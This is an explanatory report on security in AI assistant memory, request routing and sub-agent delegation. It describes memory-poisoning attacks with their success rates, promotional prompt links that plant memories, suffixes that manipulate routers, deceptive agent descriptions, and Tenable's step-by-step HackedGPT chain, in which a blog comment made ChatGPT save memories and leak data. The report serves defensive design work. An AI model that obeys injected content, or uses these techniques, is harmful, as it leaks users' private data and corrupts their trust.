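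| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | Alter pages, emails, files or tool results | 34% on OpenClaw, 67% on Hermes | 17% and 65% of written memories | Prompt injection detectors |
| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | Send emails and calendar invitations | About 98% | Acted on at an average rate of about 60% | Rules for saving, a check at retrieval |
| *MemPoison* | Talk to the agent, or alter what it reads | 91% to 100% | 77% to 95% for the whole chain, with the trigger | Filtering, paraphrasing, forgetting |

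Two of the papers suggest that Claude models are better at refusing to save a false memory than at ignoring one. In "Hidden in Memory", Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the false memories about agent actions, but acted on 60% of those it retrieved in related conversations. In Wang and colleagues' test on Hermes, where Claude Opus 4.6 decided what to save, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. It succeeded 88% of the time when other software saved the memories and the same model only wrote the answers. A company that uses a cheaper model to save memories might lose much of this protection.

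### Filtering memories

A developer could reuse a detector built for prompt injection, and Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four. The best, which prompted a large model to look for injected instructions, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with the same method, which caught 85% of emails containing orders and 6% of those that politely stated false facts.

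Another approach is to judge whether each candidate memory would be safe to keep. Torres and colleagues tested three sets of rules for this. In the middle set, a model gives several scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them. The risk is

risk = type × (1 − origin),

and the code rejects anything with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from a stranger therefore has a risk of 0.8, and the code rejects it. But contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a stranger's claim that the accountant has a new address has a risk of 0.08. If the model also rates the new address as essential for future tasks, the code saves it. This is a serious gap, since a false change of address is one of the paper's own examples of an attack.

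The strictest rules use a seven-point checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the email manipulated the first. An average of 15% of planted memories still got through with three of the models, but 77% did with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Torres and colleagues then added a check that removes suspicious memories at retrieval. With both defences, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three models, and 20% with Llama.

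The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in their tests. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and for most models the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04. The tests included genuine changes, such as extended deadlines, which a cautious filter might have blocked. But they covered only five invented working days, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. The results for warnings in "Hidden in Memory" show that a defence can look much weaker once attackers adapt to it.

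Cruder filters reduce the agent's accuracy more. Wang and colleagues tried discarding memories whose wording a language model rated as improbable, since attack text often reads oddly. The strictest setting reduced MemPoison's success rate to 40%, from 88% at the loosest. It also reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%, because it discarded real memories too.

### Links that write the user's message

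Even a perfect record of which text came from the user's message would not show that the user wrote it. Many assistants accept links that contain a ready-written prompt. When someone clicks one, the assistant opens with that prompt in the message box and may act on it immediately. Software that looks only at the structure of the conversation will treat the prompt as the user's words. Likewise, URL provenance rules would probably treat any address in the prompt as one the user had typed.

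Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links for marketing. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button whose prompt tells the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Suppose the owner clicks one on a lender's blog. Weeks later, when she asks where to refinance her oven, the assistant might recommend that lender without mentioning the blog.

Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, whose makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

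These figures show that companies are trying this, but not how well it works. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any recommendation changed. It demonstrates one memory being saved, using an invented website, and says that results vary between assistants and over time. It also says that Copilot no longer does some of the things people had reported. Microsoft may have undercounted, because it looked for links in emails and most of these buttons are presumably on websites. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that inflates the finding to "over 50 companies", apparently by counting prompts as companies.

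A criminal could spread the same kind of link through an advert that used the claude.com redirect from Oasis Security's "Claudy Day". Anyone who clicked would land in a Claude conversation with the attacker's prompt already filled in. Someone who checked the address before clicking, as Microsoft advises, would see nothing wrong.

### Confirmation, source records and expiry

An assistant could ask the user to approve each memory. This might not be much of a nuisance, since the 65 ChatGPT users whose memories Dash, Das and colleagues studied had only about 32 each on average. Asking for approval would be harder with ChatGPT's background summaries, because there is no single moment at which to ask.

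The request for approval should appear in a separate window, because an assistant that accepted approval in the chat could mistake a "yes" to something else for consent. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested an attack that uses a hidden instruction for the agent to save something the next time the user gives an ordinary positive reply, such as "yes". OpenClaw saved the planted content in 68% of these tests and Hermes in 76%. The window should also show where the memory came from. The owner may approve "Prefers Northside Lending for equipment loans" if it sounds plausible, but not if she sees that it came from Northside's blog. None of the four papers tested whether users would catch planted memories this way.

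To show where a memory came from, the software has to record its source. The model can't reliably identify which text a memory came from, so a cautious system would mark as doubtful every memory written while outside text was in the context window. This would include true memories, such as one about a colleague the owner mentions while discussing the grant page. The software also has to keep the record of sources when it merges memories. Otherwise, it could attribute a summary entirely to the owner even if it combines one planted fact with nine real ones.

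Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. In the earlier calculation, if the memory lasted for three conversations instead of ten, the chance of at least one effect would fall from 0.80 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.44. But letting the software choose what to forget may not help much. Wang and colleagues tested a system that gradually forgets less important memories. As ordinary conversation grew from 10 to 40 rounds, MemPoison's success rate fell from 95% to 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 94% to 86%. An attacker can make a planted memory look important, so the system may forget real ones first.

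A fixed expiry date avoids this problem, but the owner would have to keep reminding the assistant about her loan. If the software has recorded the source of each memory, it could set an expiry date only on those that may have come from outside text. She could keep one of these memories for longer by confirming it.

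## Choosing the model or agent that handles the request

A false memory of the accountant's address can send the bakery owner's accounts to the wrong place only if her assistant sends an email. Whether the assistant can do that depends partly on which agent the router chooses, because only some agents have access to email.

People use "routing" for three choices. An assistant may choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for the same job. It may choose between agents with different instructions and tools, such as one that reads web pages and one that sends email. A running agent also chooses which of its tools to call.

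If the router picks the wrong model, the user gets a worse answer or someone pays too much for it. If it picks the wrong agent, the request may go to one that can't do the job, or to one that has unnecessary access to the user's email. Picking the wrong tool often matters least, because the agent sees the result and can try another, unless the tool has already sent or deleted something.

### Four ways to choose

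Suppose the assistant has a research agent that opens web pages, a writing agent that drafts documents, and an email agent. The owner's request, "Read https://example.org/grant and tell me whether I should apply", should go to the research agent. All four common methods can route it correctly, but they fail in different ways. The rules and numbers below are invented.

The simplest method is a list of rules that code checks in order. Here, a message containing "email" or "send" goes to the email agent, one containing "draft" or "form" goes to the writing agent, and one containing a web address goes to the research agent. The owner's message contains a web address and none of those four words, so it goes to the research agent. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they match words rather than meaning. If the code also scanned the grant page, the sentence "Send the form by 1 May" would route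 the request to the email agent.

A trained classifier learns from past requests that people have labelled with the right agent. It gives each agent a score s and converts the scores to probabilities by calculating e^s for each agent and dividing by the total:

| Agent | Score, message only | Probability | Score, message and page | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2.0 | 72% | 2.0 | 33% |
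| Writing | 0.5 | 16% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Email | 0.2 | 12% | 2.5 | 55% |

The page's instructions about sending in a form raise the email agent's score.

The third method compares the request with example requests for each agent, using the same cosine similarity as a memory search. Suppose an embedding has three numbers that measure how much a text concerns judging something, writing a document and sending a message. The embedding of the owner's message is (4, 1, 0). The research agent's example, "Is this offer any good?", is (1, 0, 0), which gives a similarity of 0.97. "Fill in this application" is (1, 3, 0) and scores 0.54, while the email agent's example, "Send this to my supplier", is (0, 1, 3) and scores 0.08. If the software first adds a stored memory that her accountant likes an email about anything involving money, the request's embedding might become (4, 2, 5). The scores would then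 be 0.60, 0.47 and 0.80, so the software would choose the email agent instead of the research agent.

Real routers store many example requests and often choose the agent that is most common among the few examples nearest to the new request, a method called k-nearest neighbours (kNN). To choose a model instead of an agent, the router can find similar past questions and pick the model that answered the most of them correctly.

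In the fourth method, a language model reads the request and a short description of each agent, then outputs the name of one agent. Code then starts that agent. A developer can add an agent just by describing it, and the model can handle unusual wording. But each decision requires a model call, and if the router reads the grant page, an instruction injected there could lead it to choose an agent with email access.

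### When a stronger model is worth the cost

Let v be the value of a correct answer, and let p_strong and p_weak be the chances that a stronger and a weaker model give one. The router should use the stronger model when

v × (p_strong − p_weak) > extra cost.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $0.10, and the stronger model is right 90% of the time but costs $0.015 more per request than the weaker one. If the weaker model is right 70% of the time, the gain from using the stronger model is $0.10 × 0.2 = $0.020, so it is worth using. If the weaker model is right 80% of the time, the gain is only $0.010, so it isn't. The break-even point is 75%, so the router has to estimate the weaker model's chances quite accurately.

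This version assumes that a wrong answer has no value but does no harm. If a wrong answer also does harm valued at h, each model's expected value is p × v − (1 − p) × h, and the gain from the stronger model becomes (v + h) × (p_strong − p_weak). With h at $0.10, the stronger model is worth using even when the weaker one is right 80% of the time. The owner could lose a day on an application she wasn't eligible to make, so h may matter more than v.

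The rule also depends on who sets v. The owner gets most of the benefit of a better answer, but on a flat monthly subscription the company pays the extra cost. A router designed to protect the company's margins could use a lower v than the owner would choose.

Researchers often write the same trade-off as a score for each model,

U = (1 − λ) × p − λ × c,

where c is the model's cost on a standard scale and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters. Choosing the higher score is equivalent to the rule above with v = (1 − λ)/λ. At λ = 0.2, a correct answer is worth four units of cost, and at λ = 0.5 it is worth one.

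### How well routers predict

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that using an ensemble of models dates from around 2018. Early research on routing between language models mostly considered one small model and one large one. RouteLLM (2024) trained its router on preference data, which consists of records of which of two answers people preferred.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on the same questions and models. One part of their test used 20 small models and 15 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores, which include these:

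| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick a model at random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, a trained router | 61.3% |
| Always use the best single model | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9% |
| Use the best model for each set of questions, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
| Use a model that got the question right, if any did | 91.6% |

The best router beat the best single model by about four points, and RouterDC did worse than using no router. Avengers came close to the result of sending all mathematics questions to one model and all coding questions to another. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of routing comes from recognising broad subjects like these.

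The last row, the oracle, overstates how much routing could still improve results. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict which. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this kind of luck by running nine models ten times on each question and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained, so luck explains little of the gap in that test.

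Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. kNN, one of the simplest methods, scored highest or second-highest on every benchmark. The leading methods were just as close when the researchers included cost.

The routers mostly learned which models are good on average and missed the questions where a usually weaker model was right. In the test with nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap to the oracle. Eight of the routers gained only 1.24 points of accuracy on average when given about ten times as much data, larger text encoders and more thorough training. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of each model's answer before it chooses.

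This is a problem for the cost rule, which depends on the weaker model's chance of answering this particular question correctly. If the router has only the weaker model's 80% average on grant questions, it will use that model for the owner's question. If an unusual catch in her question lowers the real chance to 30%, the stronger model would have been worth $0.060 and cost an extra $0.015.

Routing can still save money. In a second test with 13 leading models, Li and colleagues found that the best routers could match GPT-5, the most accurate model, at up to 31.7% lower cost, or beat its accuracy by up to 4%. Several other routers couldn't match GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower, but it chose from a different set of models, so its routing decisions may not be the only reason for the gap.

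These benchmarks mostly use questions with checkable answers, and Li and colleagues did not include very long prompts. A request with an added web page and memories could be harder to route. Accuracy and price also leave out waiting time. In their data, two models with similar accuracy and cost took roughly 262 and 32 seconds on a tool-use benchmark.

### Choosing among many tools

Adding tools gives an agent more abilities but also more ways to choose wrongly. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Software can reduce this token use by searching the tools first and showing the model only a shortlist, but the search gets harder as the library grows. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), doubling a library from 4,000 to 8,000 tools reduced the F1 score of a basic search method from 0.50 to 0.42, and that of a method that searched over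 several turns from 0.57 to 0.52. F1 combines the share of selected tools that were right with the share of right tools that were selected.

Similar tools cause much of the difficulty. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes how near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, can push the right tool off the shortlist. Even if the right tool is shortlisted, the model still has to tell it apart from its near-duplicates. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that showing 100 candidates instead of 10 lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points.

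Adding tools doesn't always reduce accuracy. *TimeART* (2026) gave two models between 5 and 21 tools for analysing data that changes over time. As the number of tools rose, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.3% for the model that hadn't been trained to use them, but rose from 48.5% to 57.1% for the one that had. This result is encouraging for a company that controls its own tools, but less so for an assistant that lets users install new ones, because its model hasn't been trained on those.

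These experiments all involve tools, but choosing an agent from its description is much the same problem. The bakery owner's three agents are easy to tell apart, but an office assistant with 40 agents, six of which handle "documents", would probably choose the wrong one more often.

### OpenAI's router

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that handled requests from hundreds of millions of people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as asking ChatGPT to think hard. OpenAI trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. It planned to eventually combine the models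 into one.

The Decoder reported that some users suspected the router of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, raising paying users' reasoning limits and bringing back the older GPT-4o. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the share among Plus subscribers had risen from 7% to 24%. These figures are evidence against the idea that the router mainly saved money, but they don't show how often it sent hard questions to the fast model.

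#### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI added a second kind of routing, based on risk. Reece (2025) quotes its announcement that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

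Users objected to having to ask which model they were using. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify people when it switched models. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of paying for GPT-4o but being unable to keep a conversation on it.

The cost rule helps explain why OpenAI might override a user's choice. If a bad answer could contribute to a suicide, h is very large, so even a small improvement in the chance of a good answer justifies switching. This is a reasonable argument for the switch, but it doesn't justify hiding the switch from users. A short notice would have let them understand why the tone had changed and report mistakes.

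#### From automatic routing to a menu

OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models on 11 December 2025, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who told WIRED that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. The two explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may leave. The Decoder also points to the cost of running reasoning models.

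The change also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. It had already updated the default model in October, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this reduced undesirable responses about mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. If the default model handles these conversations well, a routing mistake is less likely to cause harm. Both safety claims rest on OpenAI's own evaluations, though.

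In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A later redesign moved the Auto option into a "Configure" menu, The Decoder reported.

Now most of the choice belongs to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu of thinking levels, and when a user selects GPT-6, the same model powers every level from Instant to Extra High. The user is therefore mainly choosing how long one model thinks. Some automatic routing remains:

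- On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the user's reasoning allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls it.
- On Enterprise and Edu plans, Instant no longer switches to a higher level unless the workspace has specialised medical routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance.
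- When users reach a limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, for instance, it replaces GPT-6 Pro with GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level.

The last of these is unrelated to the question, so the bakery owner could get a worse answer about her grant if she had asked too many other questions that week.

### A choice of agent is a choice of permissions

The models in OpenAI's menu differ mainly in ability, speed and cost, but agents also differ in the data and tools they can use. When a router picks the email agent, that agent can access the user's inbox and send messages as it handles the request. An ordinary classification error can therefore give software access to these functions when the user never intended to use them.

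In Omi, for example, questions that need personal context go to an agent whose tools can search Gmail and read health data, but can also create, change and delete calendar events. Answering "What did I discuss with John yesterday?" requires reading the owner's data, but not access to a tool that deletes appointments.

Omi limits the agent's tools to some extent. It loads tools only for services the user has connected, and apps that answer in character can have a smaller set. It could also route questions that only need information down a separate path, with no tools that can change anything. Nobody would then have to rely on the agent's judgment to avoid misusing those tools.

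### Inputs that change the route

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can make a router send a request to the stronger model by adding a short sequence of text. The sequence did not depend on the request, so an attacker could reuse it. The attack worked on several open-source and commercial routers, including when the attacker didn't know how the router worked inside.

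The obvious person to use this attack is a customer who wants answers from an expensive model at a low price. Suppose a service normally sends 20% of requests to a model that costs $0.015 more per request. The extra cost is $3 per 1,000 requests, but it rises to $15 if a customer gets every request sent to that model. The customer loses nothing, because the added text did not make the answers worse.

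Filtering out odd-looking text is not an effective defence. Shafran and colleagues could make sequences that were fairly probable under a language model, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block genuine requests.

Someone who controls a web page may instead want the request to go to a weaker model. In Khodayari and colleagues' plain-text tests, small models followed injected instructions more often than the others did. If the router reads the fetched page, an attacker could try to make the request look trivial, so that a weaker model handles it and is more likely to obey the rest of the page. Shafran and colleagues' main result is about pushing requests up to stronger models, so it doesn't establish how well this would work. Routing only on the user's typed words would block attacks on the router through the page, but a customer could still type the sequence in.

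### Misleading agent descriptions

A router that reads descriptions also relies on the people who wrote them to be accurate. That is fine when one company builds all the agents, but it becomes a problem when outside developers can add their own, as Omi allows with tools from third-party apps that the user has enabled.

Suppose the owner installs an invoicing agent whose description claims that it is the best choice for any question about money. A language model may send it the grant question because of this claim, even though the agent has no information about grants. The developer may only want people to use its product more, like the companies that Microsoft found planting memories to promote themselves. A malicious developer could use the same description to collect the owner's questions and any private information the assistant sends with them.

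This attack doesn't need a hostile web page or a planted memory. The router may read the agent's description with every request, including requests the owner considers private. The description could also contain instructions, such as to avoid a competitor's agent.

An attacker could also crowd out a genuine agent by registering near-duplicates. If the software shortlists the five agents whose descriptions are most similar to the request, an attacker could register five that closely match common questions about grants. The genuine research agent might then rank sixth and be left off the shortlist. Even a good model can't correct this, because it has only the attacker's agents to choose from.

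The operator can test each agent and write its description itself, or route requests by how well each agent has answered earlier ones. Under a method such as kNN, an agent would have to answer similar questions well before the router chose it. But a new agent has no results yet, and an attacker's agent could answer well until its record was good enough for it to be chosen. The operator can also require agents to have distinct names and purposes, which would reduce accidental routing errors too.

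### Limiting the damage from a wrong route

The most reliable protection is to set the permissions before the router runs. If the user's settings allow a request to involve reading web pages but not sending email, ordinary code could offer the router only agents within that limit. A misleading page or description could still cause the router to choose a bad agent, but that agent couldn't email the user's loan balance to a stranger.

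If a model sets the limit by working out the necessary permissions from the request, it can make the same mistakes as a router. A button that the owner presses to allow email for one task avoids this, but she has to remember to press it. If she asks the assistant to read the grant page and "let my accountant know" without pressing it, a strict system would read the page but not send the email, and should tell her why.

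A router can also abstain when its top choice has a low probability, and pass the request to a general model that has no access to private data or to tools that can take actions. With a threshold of 60%, the classifier in the earlier table would choose the research agent from the message alone, at 72%, but abstain after reading the page, when its top choice, the email agent, had only 55%. Abstaining works better against accidents than attacks, because an attacker who can raise the email agent's probability to 55% may be able to raise it to 90%.

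Asking the user is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the interruption. If p is the chance that the router is right, L is the cost of a wrong route and q is the cost of asking, the router should ask when

(1 − p) × L > q.

If the router is 72% confident and a question costs the owner $0.02 in time and annoyance, it should ask when a mistake would cost more than about $0.07. A poor answer that she can correct by asking again may cost less than that, but emailing her loan details to the wrong person would cost far more.

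When an assistant asks a user to approve an agent, the question should state what the agent will be able to do. For example, a user may only want to know whether to apply for something, and may have just read about a form to send in. "Use the email agent?" sounds harmless to her, but "Allow access to your inbox and permission to send messages?" gives her a reason to say no.

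## What a sub-agent receives, may do and returns

To send the bakery owner's accountant a summary of the grant, the email agent needs access to the inbox and the text of the summary. Another part of the assistant then has to find out whether the email went out. So the developer has to decide how much of the conversation each agent reads, what it can do, and who reads what it produces.

### Delegation and handoff

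In delegation, the orchestrator gives a sub-agent a task, receives a result and stays in charge of the answer. In a handoff, another agent takes over the conversation and replies to the user directly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Orchestration and handoffs*, treats the choice of which agent owns the final answer as the first design decision. OpenAI refers to delegation as "agents as tools" because the orchestrator calls a sub-agent much as it would call a web reader.

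A handoff suits a customer who wants a refund, since the refund agent may need to ask several questions. Delegation suits the bakery owner better, because she wants one answer and the orchestrator can consider the grant's rules, her staff and her loan together.

The two also differ in how much of the earlier conversation the next agent receives. OpenAI says that in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the agent that takes over in a handoff receives all of it unless the developer sets a filter. In Anthropic's equivalent, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is a "fork" of the existing one, and only its final message goes back to the parent.

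Suppose the assistant has fetched the grant page and then hands the conversation to the email agent. With OpenAI's default, the email agent would read the page, any hidden instruction in it and the owner's loan balance. Under delegation, it would read only what the orchestrator wrote for it. Developers can also limit what a handoff includes. *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes filters for the messages an agent receives and those it returns. One filter returns only the agent's last message.

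### Context, tools and result

A delegation has three parts: the context that the orchestrator passes, the tools that the sub-agent may use, and the result that it returns. If the owner asks the assistant to read the grant page, advise her and send her accountant a summary, a cautious design might look like this:

| | Research agent | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The page's address, and questions about the grant's size, deadline, staff limit and loan rules | The summary and the accountant's saved address |
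| Tools | Web reader | Sending one email to that address |
| Result | Answers to the four questions | Sent or not sent |

The orchestrator keeps the stored memories to itself, asks the research agent only for the loan rules, and compares the two. Asking whether a bakery with an $18,000 loan qualifies would get the same information, but it would also put the loan in the context window of the one agent that reads a stranger's page. The drawback of asking only for the rules is that the research agent isn't told what matters to the owner. If the page excludes anyone who bought an oven in the past year, the agent may leave that out because the request didn't mention ovens.

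Too little context also wastes work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version of Claude's Research feature whose lead agent gave sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The research agent can receive all of these without any information about the owner's finances.

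Developers can use ordinary software to enforce limits on which tools a sub-agent may use. One of Anthropic's examples is a code reviewer that can read and search files but not change them. According to Anthropic, developers can also stop Claude from delegating to sub-agents at all in Claude Code.

#### AG Studio's five agents

AG Studio, a product for building dashboards, comes with five agents. AG Grid's *Default Agents* lists what each may do. A widget is one chart or figure on the dashboard, and the schema describes the available data sources and fields.

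| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can delegate to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Schema, page, plan | The plan's status, the conversation's name | All four others |
| Planning | Schema, page, plan | Creates the plan | Nobody |
| Data | Schema and the data itself | Nothing | Nobody |
| Page | Schema, page, plan | Layout and page filters | Nobody |
| Widget | Schema, plan, widget settings | Widget settings and filters | Nobody |

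When a user asks for a dashboard, the Lead inspects the schema and has the Planning agent write a plan. The Page agent then places empty widgets, and Widget agents fill them in, sometimes in parallel. Each Widget agent receives one widget's ID and the matching item from the plan. When a specialist finishes, it calls a tool that returns control to the Lead. AG Grid describes the Lead as handing off to the Planning agent, but this is delegation because the Lead regains control.

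No specialist can both query the data and change the dashboard, and none can call another specialist. If someone hid an instruction in a customer record, the Data agent might read it, but it could only run more queries and return an answer. The Lead would then read that answer and can call every specialist, so if the answer repeated the instruction, the Lead could pass it on to the agents that change the dashboard.

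### What more agents gain and cost

Anthropic reported that its research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the answer by dividing the work among sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

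Much of this gain probably comes from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic warns that teams are poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. At the time, it said this included most coding tasks.

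Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and budget of reasoning tokens. The table shows how teams with an orchestrator did:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
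|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | A junior financial analyst's work | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Across all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results ranged from +80.8% to −70.0%. The finance tasks are easy to divide, so one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A team had one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly.

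Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is their best-supported result, though two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. They tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can do more alone, so a team would be worthwhile for fewer of these tasks.

The paper reports that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as teams with an orchestrator, yet both had success rates of about 46% on supposedly equal token budgets. Both findings can be true only if the budget leaves out some tokens, perhaps those in messages between agents. The paper also reports an "overhead" of 285% for these teams, but this counts turns rather than tokens. The teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

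The bill for a team of agents depends on its total token use, which can rise even when each agent uses less. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

The owner's question involves one page and a short comparison, so a single agent would probably answer it about as well as a team, for less money. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and lists isolation among the few good reasons to add another. The case for a separate research agent here depends on whether isolation protects the owner's data.

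### The isolation argument

The argument for a separate browsing agent goes like this:

1. The browsing agent is the one that reads hostile pages.
2. The browsing agent has no access to the user's stored memories.
3. Therefore, a hostile page cannot get at the memories.

The argument is appealing because the second premise doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Even a browsing agent that follows every instruction on a page cannot reveal a loan balance it never received.

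#### From a blog comment to ChatGPT's memory

In its "HackedGPT" research of November 2025, Tenable found a way around this kind of isolation in ChatGPT. A second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT, seemed to read the pages ChatGPT opened, though Tenable could only infer this from outside the system. In one test, a user had a stored memory asking for emojis in every response, but SearchGPT's response contained none, which suggests that it had no access to the memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes the separation as "presumably intended" to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

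The attack had several steps:

1. The attacker left an instruction in the comments under a blog post.
2. The user asked ChatGPT to summarise the post.
3. SearchGPT read the comment, followed it, and ended its summary with new instructions addressed to ChatGPT.
4. The summary became part of the conversation.
5. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the conversation so far and followed the instructions, as if they came from its own earlier reply.
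6. ChatGPT, which did have access to private data, sent it out through image links that exploited the gap in url_safe.

Tenable calls the fifth step "conversation injection". The instructions would normally have been visible in the summary, but a display bug let the attacker hide them. The model read text that came after the first word on the opening line of a code block, but ChatGPT's website did not show it, so the user would have seen an ordinary summary.

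SearchGPT could also get ChatGPT to save a memory. Tenable used this to store a request that ChatGPT leak private information in every response, and the request still worked in new conversations. An attacker could therefore read and write memories through SearchGPT, even though SearchGPT had no direct access to them.

In a variant, Tenable built a website on a very narrow subject, got it into the search index and served the injected instruction only to SearchGPT. A simple question about that subject then brought the page up, without the user having to name it.

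#### What Tenable confirmed on GPT-5

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. It published demonstrations of three attacks on GPT-5: a malicious link added to a summary, the theft of private data through a blog comment, and the search variant. Its only published demonstration of the planted memory was on GPT-4o.

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix "some" of the vulnerabilities but doesn't specify which. Its separate advisory on planting memories lists that flaw as unpatched, but the advisory's timeline ends in March 2025. Neither account shows whether any of these attacks would still work on ChatGPT.

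#### The missing premise

As far as Tenable could tell, SearchGPT had no access to memories, so the second premise was true, but the conclusion was still false. The argument also has to assume that nothing in the browsing agent's result can instruct a model that does have access. In ChatGPT, the result was free text, and a model with access to memories read it. The first premise also fails in practice, since SearchGPT copied the attacker's instructions into its summary and ChatGPT read them there.

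An orchestrator should therefore treat a result as untrusted if the sub-agent read anything untrusted. This applies even when the sub-agent returns only its final message, as Anthropic's sub-agents do and the UK AISI filter allows. Returning only that message saves space in the orchestrator's context window by keeping long web pages out, but the message itself can contain harmful text, as it did in Tenable's attack.

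Isolation still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to get past two models instead of one. SearchGPT alone could not leak anything from memory.

### When a web page redirects the orchestrator

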